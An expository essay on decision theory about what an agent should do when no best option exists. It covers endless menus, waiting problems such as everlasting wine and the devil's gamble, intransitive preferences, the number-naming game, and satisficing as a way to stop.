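# How a Goal-Directed Agent Should Act When No Best Action Exists

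## How a choice can lack a best option

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The agent can be a person, a company or a machine, so long as it has aims and more than one way to pursue them. The standard advice is to take the best option available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* states that rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility "(if there is one)". Most problems have such an action, but some do not, even for an agent that knows exactly what it wants and never miscalculates. Philosophers have disputed since the early 1980s what an agent should do in those cases.

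### Preference, utility and two senses of "best"

An option is anything the agent can choose, whether a single act (open the bottle tonight) or a plan (keep the bottle ten years, then open it). The agent's menu is the set of options available to it. An agent strictly prefers one option to another when it likes the first more, is indifferent when it likes them equally, and weakly prefers the first when it likes it at least as much as the second. Baumann points out in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) that strict preference and indifference can both be defined in terms of weak preference. Indifference is weak preference in both directions, and strict preference is weak preference in only one.

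Theorists usually require an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if an agent who weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z.

An outcome's utility is a number that is higher the more the agent likes the outcome. When the agent is unsure which outcome an option will bring, it calculates the option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1/4 chance of 10 units and a 3/4 chance of 2 units has an expected utility of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Some comparisons don't require probabilities. If one bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails, the first is better however the coin lands, so it dominates the second, which is called a dominated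 option.

A best option is at least as good as every other on the menu, while a maximal option is one that no other option beats. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, calls an action optimal when no alternative has a higher expected value, which is the definition of a maximal option. If every option has an ordinary finite value, a maximal option is also a best one, because of any two such numbers one is at least as large as the other. But a maximal option may not be best when the agent cannot rank some pair of options.

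A menu's maximum is the highest value that any of its options has, while its supremum is the lowest number that no option's value exceeds. On a menu with the values 1, 2 and 3, both are 3. On an endless menu with the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the supremum is 1, but there is no maximum because no option is worth 1.

### Why a finite menu has a best option

Suppose the menu is finite and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The agent can start with the first option, compare it with the second, and keep the one it prefers. It then compares that option with the third, and so on through the menu. In a tie, it keeps the option it already has. With ten options, one is left after nine comparisons.

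The final surviving option is a best one. It is at least as good as every option it was compared with directly. Any option eliminated earlier lost to one that either survived or later lost to another, so by transitivity the final survivor is at least as good as all of these too. The argument needs completeness so that every comparison has a result, transitivity so that earlier results apply to each new survivor, and finiteness so that the comparisons end.

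*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the example of someone dressing for a party who owns finitely many clothes, including a pair of green trousers that goes better than any other pair with every possible combination of shoes, socks and the rest. Any best outfit must include the green trousers, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve it, and at least one outfit is best because there are finitely many. People rely on this argument without noticing, but it works only if a best outfit exists. That can be false when there are infinitely many outfits, and the rule "always take the dominant part" then loses its support. The paper also describes a puzzle, Satan's apple, in which following the rule piece by piece ends in disaster.

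### Endless menus

The mildest case is one in which the options' values keep rising towards a limit that none of them reaches. Suppose option n is worth 1 − 1/n, for every whole number n from 1 upwards. Option n + 1 is worth 1/(n(n + 1)) more than option n, so every option is worse than the next and none is best. Arntzenius and colleagues give an example in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. No lifespan is best, because each extra year adds some value, though the total stays below a fixed bound. Still, very little is at stake once n is large. Option 1,000 is worth 0.999, and no other option is worth as much as 0.001 more.

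When utility has no upper limit, the agent cannot even aim to come close to one. In the number-naming problem, the agent names any whole number and receives that much utility. Whatever number it names, a larger one would have given it more, and it cannot name infinity because infinity is not a whole number. An online essay, *The Number Choosing Game*, uses a game of this kind to argue that perfect rationality, understood as always getting the most utility, is impossible even in theory. The lifespan story raises the same problem if each extra year is worth as much as the last. Arntzenius and colleagues observe that in such cases even the vague guideline "pick a large number" has content only relative to a threshold that the agent sets arbitrarily.

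In the waiting problem, the agent can act or wait at each step t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Acting at step t pays 1 − 1/t, and never acting pays 0. The plans "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on are therefore worth 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, climbing towards a ceiling of 1 as before. This problem is worse than the previous two in one respect, because the later the agent plans to act, the more its plan resembles never acting. For the first 999,999 steps, an agent that will act at step one million behaves exactly like one that will never act. The values of these plans approach 1, but never acting is worth 0, the same as acting at step 1.

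Mathematicians call such a jump a discontinuity, and the conditions they use to guarantee a best option, a compact menu and continuous values, are partly meant to rule it out. Because of the jump, an agent can reason soundly at each step and still end up with nothing. At step 99, acting yields about 0.9899 and waiting one more step would allow a payoff of 0.99, so the agent has a reason to wait, and it has a similar reason at every other step. If it always waits, it gets 0. In the number-naming problem, by contrast, an agent has to name a number to finish the game and then keeps what it named. If never acting yielded 1 instead of 0, waiting forever would be the best option in the waiting problem.

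A story about roubles in the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues has the same kind of jump. A bank makes infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock, at ever shorter intervals. Each time, the customer receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one in the pile. The pile grows by nine roubles with each offer, so it holds 9n roubles after n offers. At one o'clock it holds none, because the customer burned rouble number n at the nth offer, for every n.

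### Cycles and gaps

A menu of three options can also lack a best one. In Baumann's example, Fred can buy a slice of pizza for $2. For $2 more he could have a plate of spaghetti, which he likes much better, and for another $2 a saltimbocca, which he likes much better still. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, and $4 matters to Fred in a way that $2 does not, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. In Baumann's numbers, each step up gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money, a net gain of 0.199. Whichever meal Fred considers, he prefers another, so the menu has neither a best option nor a maximal one. A series of comparisons would still end with a winner, but which meal wins depends on the order in which Fred compares them.

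Baumann holds that Fred is not irrational, which is a minority view, since transitivity is an axiom of the standard theory. The numbers are hard to accept, because saving $4 in one go counts about 400 times as much as spending it in two instalments. A defender of transitivity will say that Fred should settle what $4 is worth to him and stick to it. Baumann replies that faulting Fred merely for being intransitive assumes the point in dispute. Whether or not Fred is irrational, the cycle in his preferences leaves him with no best option.

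Incomplete preferences are a less serious problem. Suppose someone can train as a doctor, train as a musician or stay at home. They prefer either career to staying at home, but they cannot rank the careers against each other and are not indifferent between them. Neither career is best, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal, meaning that no available option is preferred to them. If the menu is finite and preferences are transitive, the agent can always find a maximal option by starting with any option and switching to one it prefers until there is none left. Transitivity prevents it from returning to an option it has left, so the switching must end.

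### Why more time and knowledge do not help

A choice with no best option is different from one where the agent lacks the time, information or computing power to find the best option. In Pollock's example, an agent that can distinguish only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings faces 2^300 possible situations, about 10^90, and a plan for its whole existence would need an instruction for each. No real agent could write that plan down. Yet if the agent has finitely many actions to choose from in each situation, there are finitely many such plans, and by the argument from pairwise comparison one of them is best.

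A best plan can be easy to find even when the problem is very large. In another of Pollock's examples, 300 blocks lie on a table, each with a button that sends a robot arm to remove it. Removing a block earns $100, and each push costs $2. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push and can pay $1 between pushes to look at the table. A full policy would have to cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge. Pollock reports that everyone who tried the problem quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look.

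The number-naming problem is the reverse case. A child can compare any two of its options, but even an ideal reasoner with unlimited time can't find the best one, because none exists. The follow-up essay *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* states the necessary assumptions: there is no limit on how large a number the player can name, naming it has no drawback, and no time is lost, since the game takes place outside ordinary time. Real limits would create a best option, because a player with one minute and one sheet of paper could name only finitely many numbers, one of which would be the largest.

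Pollock argues that agents planning in the open world face both problems at once. Suppose an office robot finds that delivering a document to office 1 is better than delivering it to office 2. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better than that. If the robot can always add another worthwhile errand, no plan is optimal. A plan for the robot's whole existence would leave no room for additions, but Pollock sets such plans aside because they are far too large to construct. Pollock also raises a more serious possibility, that an agent's reasoning might keep producing better plans without limit, so that even a robot with a very fast processor would have no best plan to find.

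### From everlasting wine to a charitable trust

Pollock introduced the puzzle in a 1983 article in *Noûs*, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints it. Ordinary fine wine eventually goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it. The wine will always be better tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never tastes it. This is the waiting problem without numbers. Pollock's wording leaves open whether the wine's quality has an upper limit.

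Edward Gracely added chance and made delay painful. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells the case from his 1988 article in *Analysis*. Ms. C is in hell, and the devil offers her a single gamble, which she can take on any day. If she wins she goes to heaven, and if she loses she stays in hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, and so on. After a full year it is about 0.997268, and one more day would add only about 0.000007. But that day would bring only finite torment, while the added chance is a chance of infinite joy, so waiting another day always seems worth it. Gracely called waiting for ever "self-defeating" and left open what Ms. C should do.

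Because the stake here is infinite, unlike in the wine case, the usual expected utility formula does not rank one day above another. Half a chance of an infinite good has infinite expected utility, and so has a 0.997 chance. The argument for waiting therefore has to compare the chances directly. With finite stakes, there can again be a best day, as Nicholas Weininger noticed in response to a variant posted by Bertram. *Gambling with the devil* (Bertram 2003) lets the prisoner choose when to play. If he plays on day n, the devil tosses a fair coin n times, and a single head frees him. His chance of escape is then 1 − 1/2^n, which reaches 93.75 per cent on the fourth day. Weininger supposed that the prisoner gets used to hell, so that each day hurts a fixed fraction as much as the day before. Eternity in hell then adds up to a finite amount of suffering. If the pain halves daily, the prisoner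 should play on the first day. If each day hurts 99.99 per cent as much as the last, all the pain still to come equals 10,000 days at today's level, and he should wait until the thirteenth day, when another toss no longer reduces the risk enough to justify another day's torment.

Arntzenius and colleagues cite Landesman's 1995 version, which involves no devil, as a realistic one. A donor sets up a charitable trust whose proceeds will go to an organisation that fights famine and poverty when the trust ends. The donor expects the money to grow somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. Each year of delay lets the trust meet a larger share of the need, but if the trust never ends, it feeds nobody. A trustee who expects the money's growth to slow eventually can look for the best year to end the trust. A trustee who expects the money to outgrow the need for ever is in the same position as the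 wine's owner, except that other people go hungry during the wait.

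## One choice from an endless list of better options

The wine's owner and the trustee can always put their decisions off. In the number-naming problem, time plays no part, and the agent chooses once and keeps what it chose. People who have written about such choices agree on which of any two numbers is better, but they have given four different answers to the question of whether any choice is rational.

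### A ranking without a verdict

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. They propose ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. In their lifespan example, asking for one year is better than asking for none, asking for two is better still, and so on without end. Where utility has a ceiling, they also offer the vague advice to pick a very large number, which brings the agent very close to the ceiling.

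The ranking is hard to dispute because it adds nothing to the preferences the agent already had, but for the same reason it gives little help. An agent that knows two years are better than one still has to decide how many to ask for. The advice about large numbers is more useful, but it depends on a further judgement that small shortfalls hardly matter. It doesn't follow from the ranking alone, which places option 1,000,000 above option 1,000 just as firmly as it places option 2 above option 1.

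When the options have no upper limit, choosing a very high one can be a bad idea even if it has a higher expected utility than every option below it. *The Number Choosing Game* describes a player who starts with 100 units of utility and decides how many times to toss a coin. Each head triples the player's holdings, and a single tail wipes them out. Every extra toss multiplies expected utility by 1.5, so a plan to toss ten times has an expected utility of about 5,767 units. But a player who follows that plan has only one chance in 1,024 of ending with anything. More tosses make ruin even more likely, and a player who tosses for ever gains nothing.

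### No perfectly rational agent

*The Number Choosing Game* applies the same kind of ranking to agents. If two agents behave alike in every other situation, but one names x and the other names x + 1, the second is more rational. The game therefore has an endless series of increasingly rational agents and no perfectly rational one.

Philosophers of religion have debated a similar argument about God, which Kraay (2006) sets out in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*. If the world a creator makes could have been better, then, other things being equal, the creator's action could have been better. If the action could have been better, so could the creator. So if, for every possible world, a creator could have made a better one, no creator is unsurpassably good.

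The argument about numbers works only if perfect rationality means getting the most utility available, and several readers of the online essay rejected that definition. One said the set-up was contradictory from the start, because a utility maximizer in a world with no maximum is like an unstoppable force in a world that contains an immovable object. Another pointed to linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity under constraints. A linear programming problem either has no solution that fits the constraints, has an optimum, or is unbounded. A sensible agent would report that the number game is unbounded and move on, but the player in the story still has to name a number after making that report.

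John Q (2004), in *Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects the story itself. He argues that people are finite creatures in a finite universe, and that a decision problem is badly posed whenever a result that holds for every finite n is strictly reversed in the infinite case. A commenter, Bill Carone, recommends working with a finite bound for as long as possible and letting it grow only at the end. If the number game has a cap, the best choice is the cap. As the cap rises, the best choice rises with it without limit, and Carone holds that such cases have no mathematical answer.

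Arntzenius and colleagues considered banning problems with infinitely many options, but called this a "craven line of retreat", acceptable only as a last resort, because the ban would be ad hoc. John Q's objection matters if the number game is meant as advice, since the game is useless to people with limited time and paper. But someone who claims that rational choice is always possible, whatever the options, has to deal with merely possible cases too.

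### Any pick will do

Others say that an agent does nothing wrong by naming a number, whatever the number is. The most developed defence of this view comes from the debate about God. In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) imagine an all-powerful and all-knowing creator called Jove. Jove sets aside the worlds with unacceptable features, such as lives not worth living, and numbers the rest in order, starting with the worst. He then uses a randomizing device, which selects world 777.

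Comparing Jove with other creators helps show whether he is at fault. A creator who makes nothing does worse, since an empty world is in no way better than a world of happy creatures. Juno uses an identical device and gets world 999, but only by luck. Thor picks world 888 without a device because it is better than Jove's world 777. If Thor's principle is never to create a world when a better one is possible, it also rules out 888, and a creator who followed it would never create anything.

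William Rowe replied that Thor has a higher standard, since Jove was prepared to settle for 777 and Thor was not. In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) asked why Thor draws the line at 888. If the reason is that 888 is better than 887, Thor has an equally good reason to reject 888 in favour of 889. If Thor has no reason, the line is as arbitrary as Jove's pick. Thor could avoid this problem by appealing to a difference in kind, for instance by refusing every world that contains pointless suffering. But Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder saw no reason to believe that there are infinitely many such principles, each stricter than the last, and if the number is finite, Jove can adopt the strictest. Their argument is even stronger in the number game, where the options differ only in size, not in kind.

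*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* objects that this answer is far too lenient. An agent that took 999 units when its only other option was a million would be plainly irrational. Under this answer, however, adding endlessly many better options makes the choice of 999 acceptable, and the agent could even stop at 1. In the essay's example, the player loses a million units before the game begins, so a player who names 1 remains 999,999 units down, a horrible outcome that it could have avoided without giving anything up. Requiring a "reasonably large" number would rule this out, but there is no objective standard for what counts as reasonably large.

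In another version, the number measures how much suffering the player relieves. After naming an enormous number, the player visits a planet of torture victims whom a somewhat larger number would have saved. It would be callous to tell them that one number is as good as another. Yet if the universe contains enough suffering, there would be such a planet whatever number the player named. The example vividly shows that larger numbers are better, which nobody in the dispute denies, but it does not identify a number the player could have named without blame.

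Agents that follow a fixed rule for picking a number also behave oddly when the right to play is for sale. An agent that always names X will refuse to pay more than X, although it could profit at any price by naming a number larger than the price. An agent that names X plus whatever it paid will accept any price. A trader can buy the game back for slightly more than this agent was going to name, sell it to the agent again for a billion more than that, and keep repeating the trade. This would normally ruin an agent, but here the agent recovers all its losses by naming a large enough number, provided the trading eventually stops. An agent that names twice the price profits more when it pays more, so it has a reason to pay the seller to raise the price.

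### Every pick is wrong

If a rational agent never takes an option when a better one is available, every act in the number game is irrational, including refusing to play. The agent is then in a dilemma through no fault of its own.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar situation. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to, waits there, and is right 60 per cent of the time. Whichever city the agent settles on, it then has a reason to prefer the other. Schwarz sees two possible responses and is not sure which is right. The first is to require that a rational choice still look good once the agent has settled on it, which rules out both cities. The second is to apply that requirement only where some choice meets it, and to accept that decision theory otherwise forbids nothing. In the number game, the first response makes every pick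 wrong and the second allows any pick.

The comparison between 999 and a million suggests an argument for the dilemma. Many theories of choice include a condition economists call contraction consistency, under which an option that is permissible on a long menu remains permissible when some of the other options are removed. If 999 is permissible in the number game, then it should still be permissible when the only options are 999 and a million, which is absurd. The same argument applies to any number n when the only options are n and n + 1. So anyone who accepts the condition and thinks an agent must take the better of two options has to say that nothing in the number game is permissible.

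Those who allow an arbitrary pick must therefore stop applying the condition to endless menus. Their reason is fair. An agent that takes 999 from the short menu has turned down a best option, but the endless menu has no best option, so the agent will pass over something better whatever it does.

The 1994 paper about Jove suggests another objection, that someone who refuses every option with a better alternative will end up doing nothing, which is worse than almost any choice. But the principle forbids doing nothing too, so the problem is instead that an agent in this dilemma still has to act, and knowing that everything is forbidden does not help it choose between 1 and a million. It needs the ranking for that. Someone who believes in the dilemma and also accepts the ranking will give the same practical advice as Arntzenius and colleagues, but will also call the agent irrational whatever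 it does.

### Dominance rules on an endless menu

Part of the dispute can be stated precisely in terms of dominance. In *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) say that one option uniformly strictly dominates another if, for some positive number ε, it is better by more than ε in every possible state of the world. Under their Dominance Principle, an option dominated in this way is inadmissible. On the menu of sure payoffs 1 − 1/n, the next option dominates each one, with half the difference between their payoffs as ε, so the principle rules out the whole menu.

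A referee suggested to Schervish and colleagues that the statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose work they were extending, might have had a weaker rule in mind, which they call Dominance*. It rules out a dominated option only if the menu contains an option that nothing dominates. The list of sure payoffs contains no such option, so Dominance* leaves every payoff admissible. Schervish and colleagues report that their results, which concern forecasts and bets, hold under either rule.

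Dominance* works badly, however, if we add a single gamble that pays 1 in state A and −1000 in state B. No sure payoff dominates the gamble, because they all pay less than 1 in state A. The menu now contains an undominated option, and each sure payoff is still dominated by the next, so Dominance* rules out every option except the gamble.

The rule ignores probabilities, so it gives this result however likely B is. If B has a probability of 99 per cent, the gamble's expected utility is −989.99. Even if B has only one chance in a million, the gamble's expected utility is 0.998999, slightly less than the 0.999 that option 1,000 pays for certain. Whenever B has positive probability, some sure payoff exceeds the gamble's expected utility. The original Dominance Principle fails in the same way. Under Dominance*, the gamble helps to rule out options that it does not itself dominate, such as option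 1, which pays 0 in state B, where the gamble loses 1,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) avoids this with a rule called Undominated Dominance. The rule excludes an option only if another option is better in every state and is not itself dominated, even weakly. (One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.) Only a larger sure payoff is better than a given sure payoff in every state, and that larger payoff is itself dominated by a still larger one, so the rule permits every sure payoff. It also permits the gamble, but an agent can reject the gamble based on its expected utility.

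Undominated Dominance is too lenient in other cases. If we add a sure loss of 1000 to the original list, every other option beats it whatever happens, but the rule still permits it because each of those options is itself dominated. The natural repair is to consider how far an option falls short, as well as whether another beats it, which requires a threshold.

### Leaving the choice to chance

No ordinary probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, which is a problem for Jove's device. The device seems to offer a way out because a random draw treats all the numbers alike. But the chances must add up to exactly 1. If each number had the same positive chance, however small, enough of them together would add up to more than 1. If each had a chance of zero, the total would be 0.

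Some theorists allow probabilities that do not add up over infinitely many outcomes. Each outcome can then have probability zero, or an infinitely small one, although one of them is certain to occur. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story in which God picks one of infinitely many planets and the archangel Gabriel thinks each equally likely. Satan offers Gabriel a bet on every planet. On planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses it and otherwise receives $1/2^n. Every bet looks favourable to Gabriel because the chance of losing is infinitely small. But if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one bet and win less than $1 in total on the others. Arntzenius and colleagues think this sure loss does not show that Gabriel's beliefs are unreasonable, because it depends on infinitely many bets.

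Even a perfectly uniform draw would not solve the problem, because adding one to whatever number comes up improves any lottery over whole numbers. The new lottery pays more however the draw turns out. Kraay makes this point against Jove, noting that a creator who used Jove's device and then added one would arguably have a better procedure. So for every lottery there is a better option, and some lotteries do worse than a small number chosen outright. Suppose the player tosses a coin until it lands heads and names the number of tosses. The expected payoff is 2, so naming 3 does better. If option n pays 1 − 1/n, the same lottery is worth about 0.31, while option 2 pays 0.5 for certain. Some lotteries, like the St. Petersburg gamble, have infinite expected utility, but adding one to every prize improves them too.

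Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) raise two further problems. A creator such as Jove might discard the worse half of the acceptable worlds before using the random device, but any reason for doing this once is a reason for doing it again. And if a random device is the right way to choose a world, it seems to be the right way to choose among random devices too. Jove has to end this regress by picking a device for no reason, but if he may do that, he may also pick a world for no reason. They then admit that they were aiming for this conclusion and that Jove never needed the random device.

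### What settles the pick

Arntzenius and colleagues also ask what would cause someone to request one lifespan rather than another. They think this puzzle is old. In the story of Buridan's ass, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either, though a real donkey would go to one of them. Leibniz, who held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, argued in the *Theodicy* that there must be a best possible world, because otherwise God would not have created any.

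In both cases the agent's preferences don't single out an option, so something else has to determine the choice, such as a habit or whichever number comes to mind. In one version of the Jove story, Thor picks world 888 because he likes its simple laws or its waterfalls. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder deny that acting on this liking makes Thor more rational than Jove, but the liking would explain why he picked that world.

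The comparison with the donkey is imperfect, because the donkey loses nothing by going to the left-hand bale when the right-hand one is no better. Someone naming a number always gives up a better option, and so has a reason to reconsider until the choice is final. A commenter on *The Number Choosing Game* wrote this reasoning as a short program that starts at 1 and keeps moving to the next number as long as it is higher. The program never stops, so it never names a number. An agent that does name one must have stopped for some reason other than running out of improvements.

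## Choosing an option that is good enough

An agent can also set an aspiration level, which is its threshold for what counts as good enough, then examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Herbert Simon described people who choose this way in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), and economists and philosophers call the procedure satisficing. In the number-naming problem, an agent with an aspiration level of 1,000 that starts at 1 and works upwards will stop at 1,000. It can stop even though no best option exists, because it only needs one that reaches its threshold.

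### How satisficing works

Simon thought economists credited people with far too much knowledge and skill at calculation. He saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices work out the value and probability of every possible outcome. He suggested that they often simplify the choice by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 lines of play. In two positions he tried, searching only for clearly good moves meant examining fewer than 100 lines.

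An aspiration level can have several parts. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone going to a conference who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast. She goes through the rooms one by one and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she treats a $149 room and a $1 room alike, and she turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away. She may end up in a barely adequate room at the top of her price range.

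The aspiration level can also change. Simon suggested that it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers eventually lowers the price. Lowering the level helps to ensure that some option eventually meets it. In the number-naming problem, however, the level would only ever rise, because the agent can meet any level it sets without effort. An agent that raised its level each time it found a satisfactory number, before naming it, would never name one.

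### Stopping to save effort

People who stop at "good enough" are often maximizing. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) compares two rules for ending a search. A maximizer stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, falls below the cost of looking further. If another week of house-hunting has a one in ten chance of turning up a house worth $5,000 more to the buyer, the week is worth $500, and a buyer whose time and travel would cost $600 should stop. A satisficer might buy the same house on the same day, but would do so because it is good enough, without needing any of those figures.

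Schmidtz argues that satisficing in one part of life can help a person's life as a whole go as well as possible. Comparing brands of toothpaste takes time that could be spent on other things, and so does working out exactly when to stop comparing them. Even a careful maximizer will therefore sometimes settle for the first decent tube. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, concludes that such examples don't threaten the view that rational agents maximize, since the shopper satisfices about toothpaste in order to maximize how well life goes overall.

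A maximizer can calculate the best aspiration level. In an appendix, Simon shows that a seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best acceptance prices afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and each day on the market costs the seller $500. With an acceptance price of $190,000, the seller waits ten days on average and sells for an average of $195,000, which leaves $190,000 after costs. Acceptance prices of $180,000 and $195,000 both leave $187,500. A seller who takes the first offer above $190,000, the best acceptance price, is satisficing in order to maximize expected proceeds.

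This calculation works only if waiting eventually becomes unattractive. Simon notes that his formula requires either a final day on which the house is certain to sell or an infinite sum that converges, as it does if the seller discounts future money steeply enough. Without waiting costs, a deadline or discounting, there may be no best acceptance price.

### Knowingly taking less

Philosophers disagree about a stronger claim, that an agent may take less than it could have even when getting more would have no downside. Michael Slote, whose work Schmidtz discusses, thinks it can be rational for a house seller to accept the first good offer even if waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost, risk or worry. The seller in his example doesn't want more than a good price.

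In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker distinguishes this seller from people who take less because something else matters to them. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible might pass up the most beneficial option because it would violate a person's rights or harm their own family. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization". A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense has no such competing concern. It aims at a certain amount of some good for its own sake, not at as much as possible, and takes an option because it provides that amount. Tucker finds that almost all published defences of satisficing defend only motivated submaximization.

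Settling for a good enough option is also easier to defend when the agent doesn't know which option is better. Someone who buys a decent coat may be sure that there is a better one somewhere in the city without knowing which it is or where. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* case, and passing up the better coat is easy to defend because finding it would take work. In the *de re* case, the shopper knows that the coat on the next peg is better and costs the same, but leaves it there. That choice is harder to defend. The number-naming problem is always of this second kind, because an agent about to name 1,000 knows that 1,001 is better.

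The standard objection is that nobody can rationally refuse a better option when taking it has no downside. Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives two offers for a house at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory is no reason to choose the lower offer over the higher one. Couto, in a 2006 review of the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives a non-monetary case. Kate values geographical knowledge and could swallow a pill containing twelve units of it, but she takes one containing six, and it is hard to see anything wise or virtuous in that choice.

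Slote answers that people don't always need a reason to choose one thing over another, since a rational person may grab a blouse from the wardrobe without being able to say why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that this can be sensible for someone running late, but only because deliberating would waste her time. It doesn't follow that she could rationally look at two blouses, see that one is clearly better, and put on the other.

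Tucker replies more carefully that some reasons may make a choice acceptable without making it wrong to choose otherwise. On this view, an agent with too little must take a better option when one is available, unless something else counts against doing so. Once the agent has enough to be well off, a further improvement is still a reason to take the better option, but the agent may ignore that reason. So it may choose a life with nine million units of well-being over one with nine million and one. Tucker claims that critics of satisficing have assumed, without argument, that reasons don't work this way. He doesn't claim to have shown that they do, and he calls the result a stalemate.

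The stalemate is harder to maintain when the good is utility. If a seller cares very little about another $10,000, taking the lower offer hardly conflicts with the seller's preferences. But if utility measures how much the agent prefers each outcome, an agent that takes ten units when it could have eleven has chosen an outcome it likes less and gained nothing in return. Couto reports that the philosopher James Dreier rejects rational satisficing for this reason. The objection seems right when a best option exists and the agent can have it without giving anything up.

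### The objection on an endless menu

In the number-naming problem, the objection applies to every choice, because the agent could always have named a larger number just as easily. If this makes the satisficer irrational, then an agent that picks by lottery, habit or any other method that produces a number is irrational too, so the objection can't be a reason to replace satisficing with another method. The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts that every choice is irrational in such cases, which is the dilemma described in the previous section. Tucker reports that many other philosophers find it obvious that if a genie offers someone any level of well-being, that person can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level.

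Satisficing may therefore be able to guide a choice from an endless menu where maximizing cannot. Tenenbaum sets out a dilemma for defenders of satisficing. A general permission to take anything above a threshold would allow a seller to accept $150,000 from a buyer who has also offered $160,000 in writing, which is absurd. A permission limited to certain situations, such as those where holding out for more would bring delay and anxiety, avoids this. But a maximizer can count delay and anxiety against holding out and give the same advice. This reply fails when the situation is special because no option is best, since the maximizer still has no best option to choose, however many advantages and disadvantages it includes.

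Tucker classifies these cases as motivated submaximization, because the agent wants as much as it can get and the lack of a best option excuses it for taking less. This fits poorly with Tucker's own account of competing considerations, which must count against the better option, as a person's rights count against violating them. The lack of a best option doesn't count against naming 1,001 instead of 1,000, since it supports both equally. So it can excuse the agent for stopping somewhere, but it doesn't explain why the agent took the smaller number.

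*We Are Optimizers* argues that an agent can still optimize in these cases. It imagines an endless series of offers for a house, each 20 per cent higher than the last. Because every offer falls short of the next by the same proportion, the paper treats them as equals and counts accepting any of them as optimal. But the tenth offer is more than five times the first, and a seller who wants money is not indifferent between them. Calling both optimal preserves the claim that rational agents optimize only by removing most of what "optimize" meant. The paper is more convincing when it argues that satisficing, understood as giving up the best option for one that is good enough, requires a best option to exist. When every option is followed by a better one, the contrast between satisficers and maximizers is less sharp than when there is a best option.

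Schmidtz describes what a maximizer can do in the case of the everlasting wine. The owner could decide to drink the wine before the end of the year and then settle on New Year's Eve as the obvious day. He can't justify choosing that day over the next one, but he can justify picking some day, because the only alternative is never to drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day. If we group all the days together, he has only two options, and picking a day is the best one.

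This is a good argument for having some stopping rule, but not for any particular one, since drinking the wine tonight also counts as picking a day. Schmidtz's owner settles on New Year's Eve by setting himself a deadline, but he could have set it a year later and drunk a better wine.

### Where the threshold comes from

Simon wrote that settling for a required minimum could be close enough to optimizing for practical purposes, provided that the minimum "can be set 'reasonably.'" When there is always a better option, setting the minimum reasonably is most of the difficulty. An agent that goes through the whole numbers in order and stops at the first one that meets its aspiration level will name 1,000 if the level is 1,000 and 1,001 if the level is 1,001. Choosing a level therefore amounts to choosing a number, and there is no best level because there is no best number.

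The same thing happens to the house seller if waiting costs nothing and the offers never stop. An acceptance price of $190,000 then brings in $195,000 on average, and one of $199,000 brings in $199,500. Each increase in the acceptance price raises the average sale price, until the acceptance price reaches $200,000 and the chance of ever selling drops to zero. The seller knows the odds of every offer and can compare any two acceptance prices, but there is no best one, just as there was no best date in the waiting problem.

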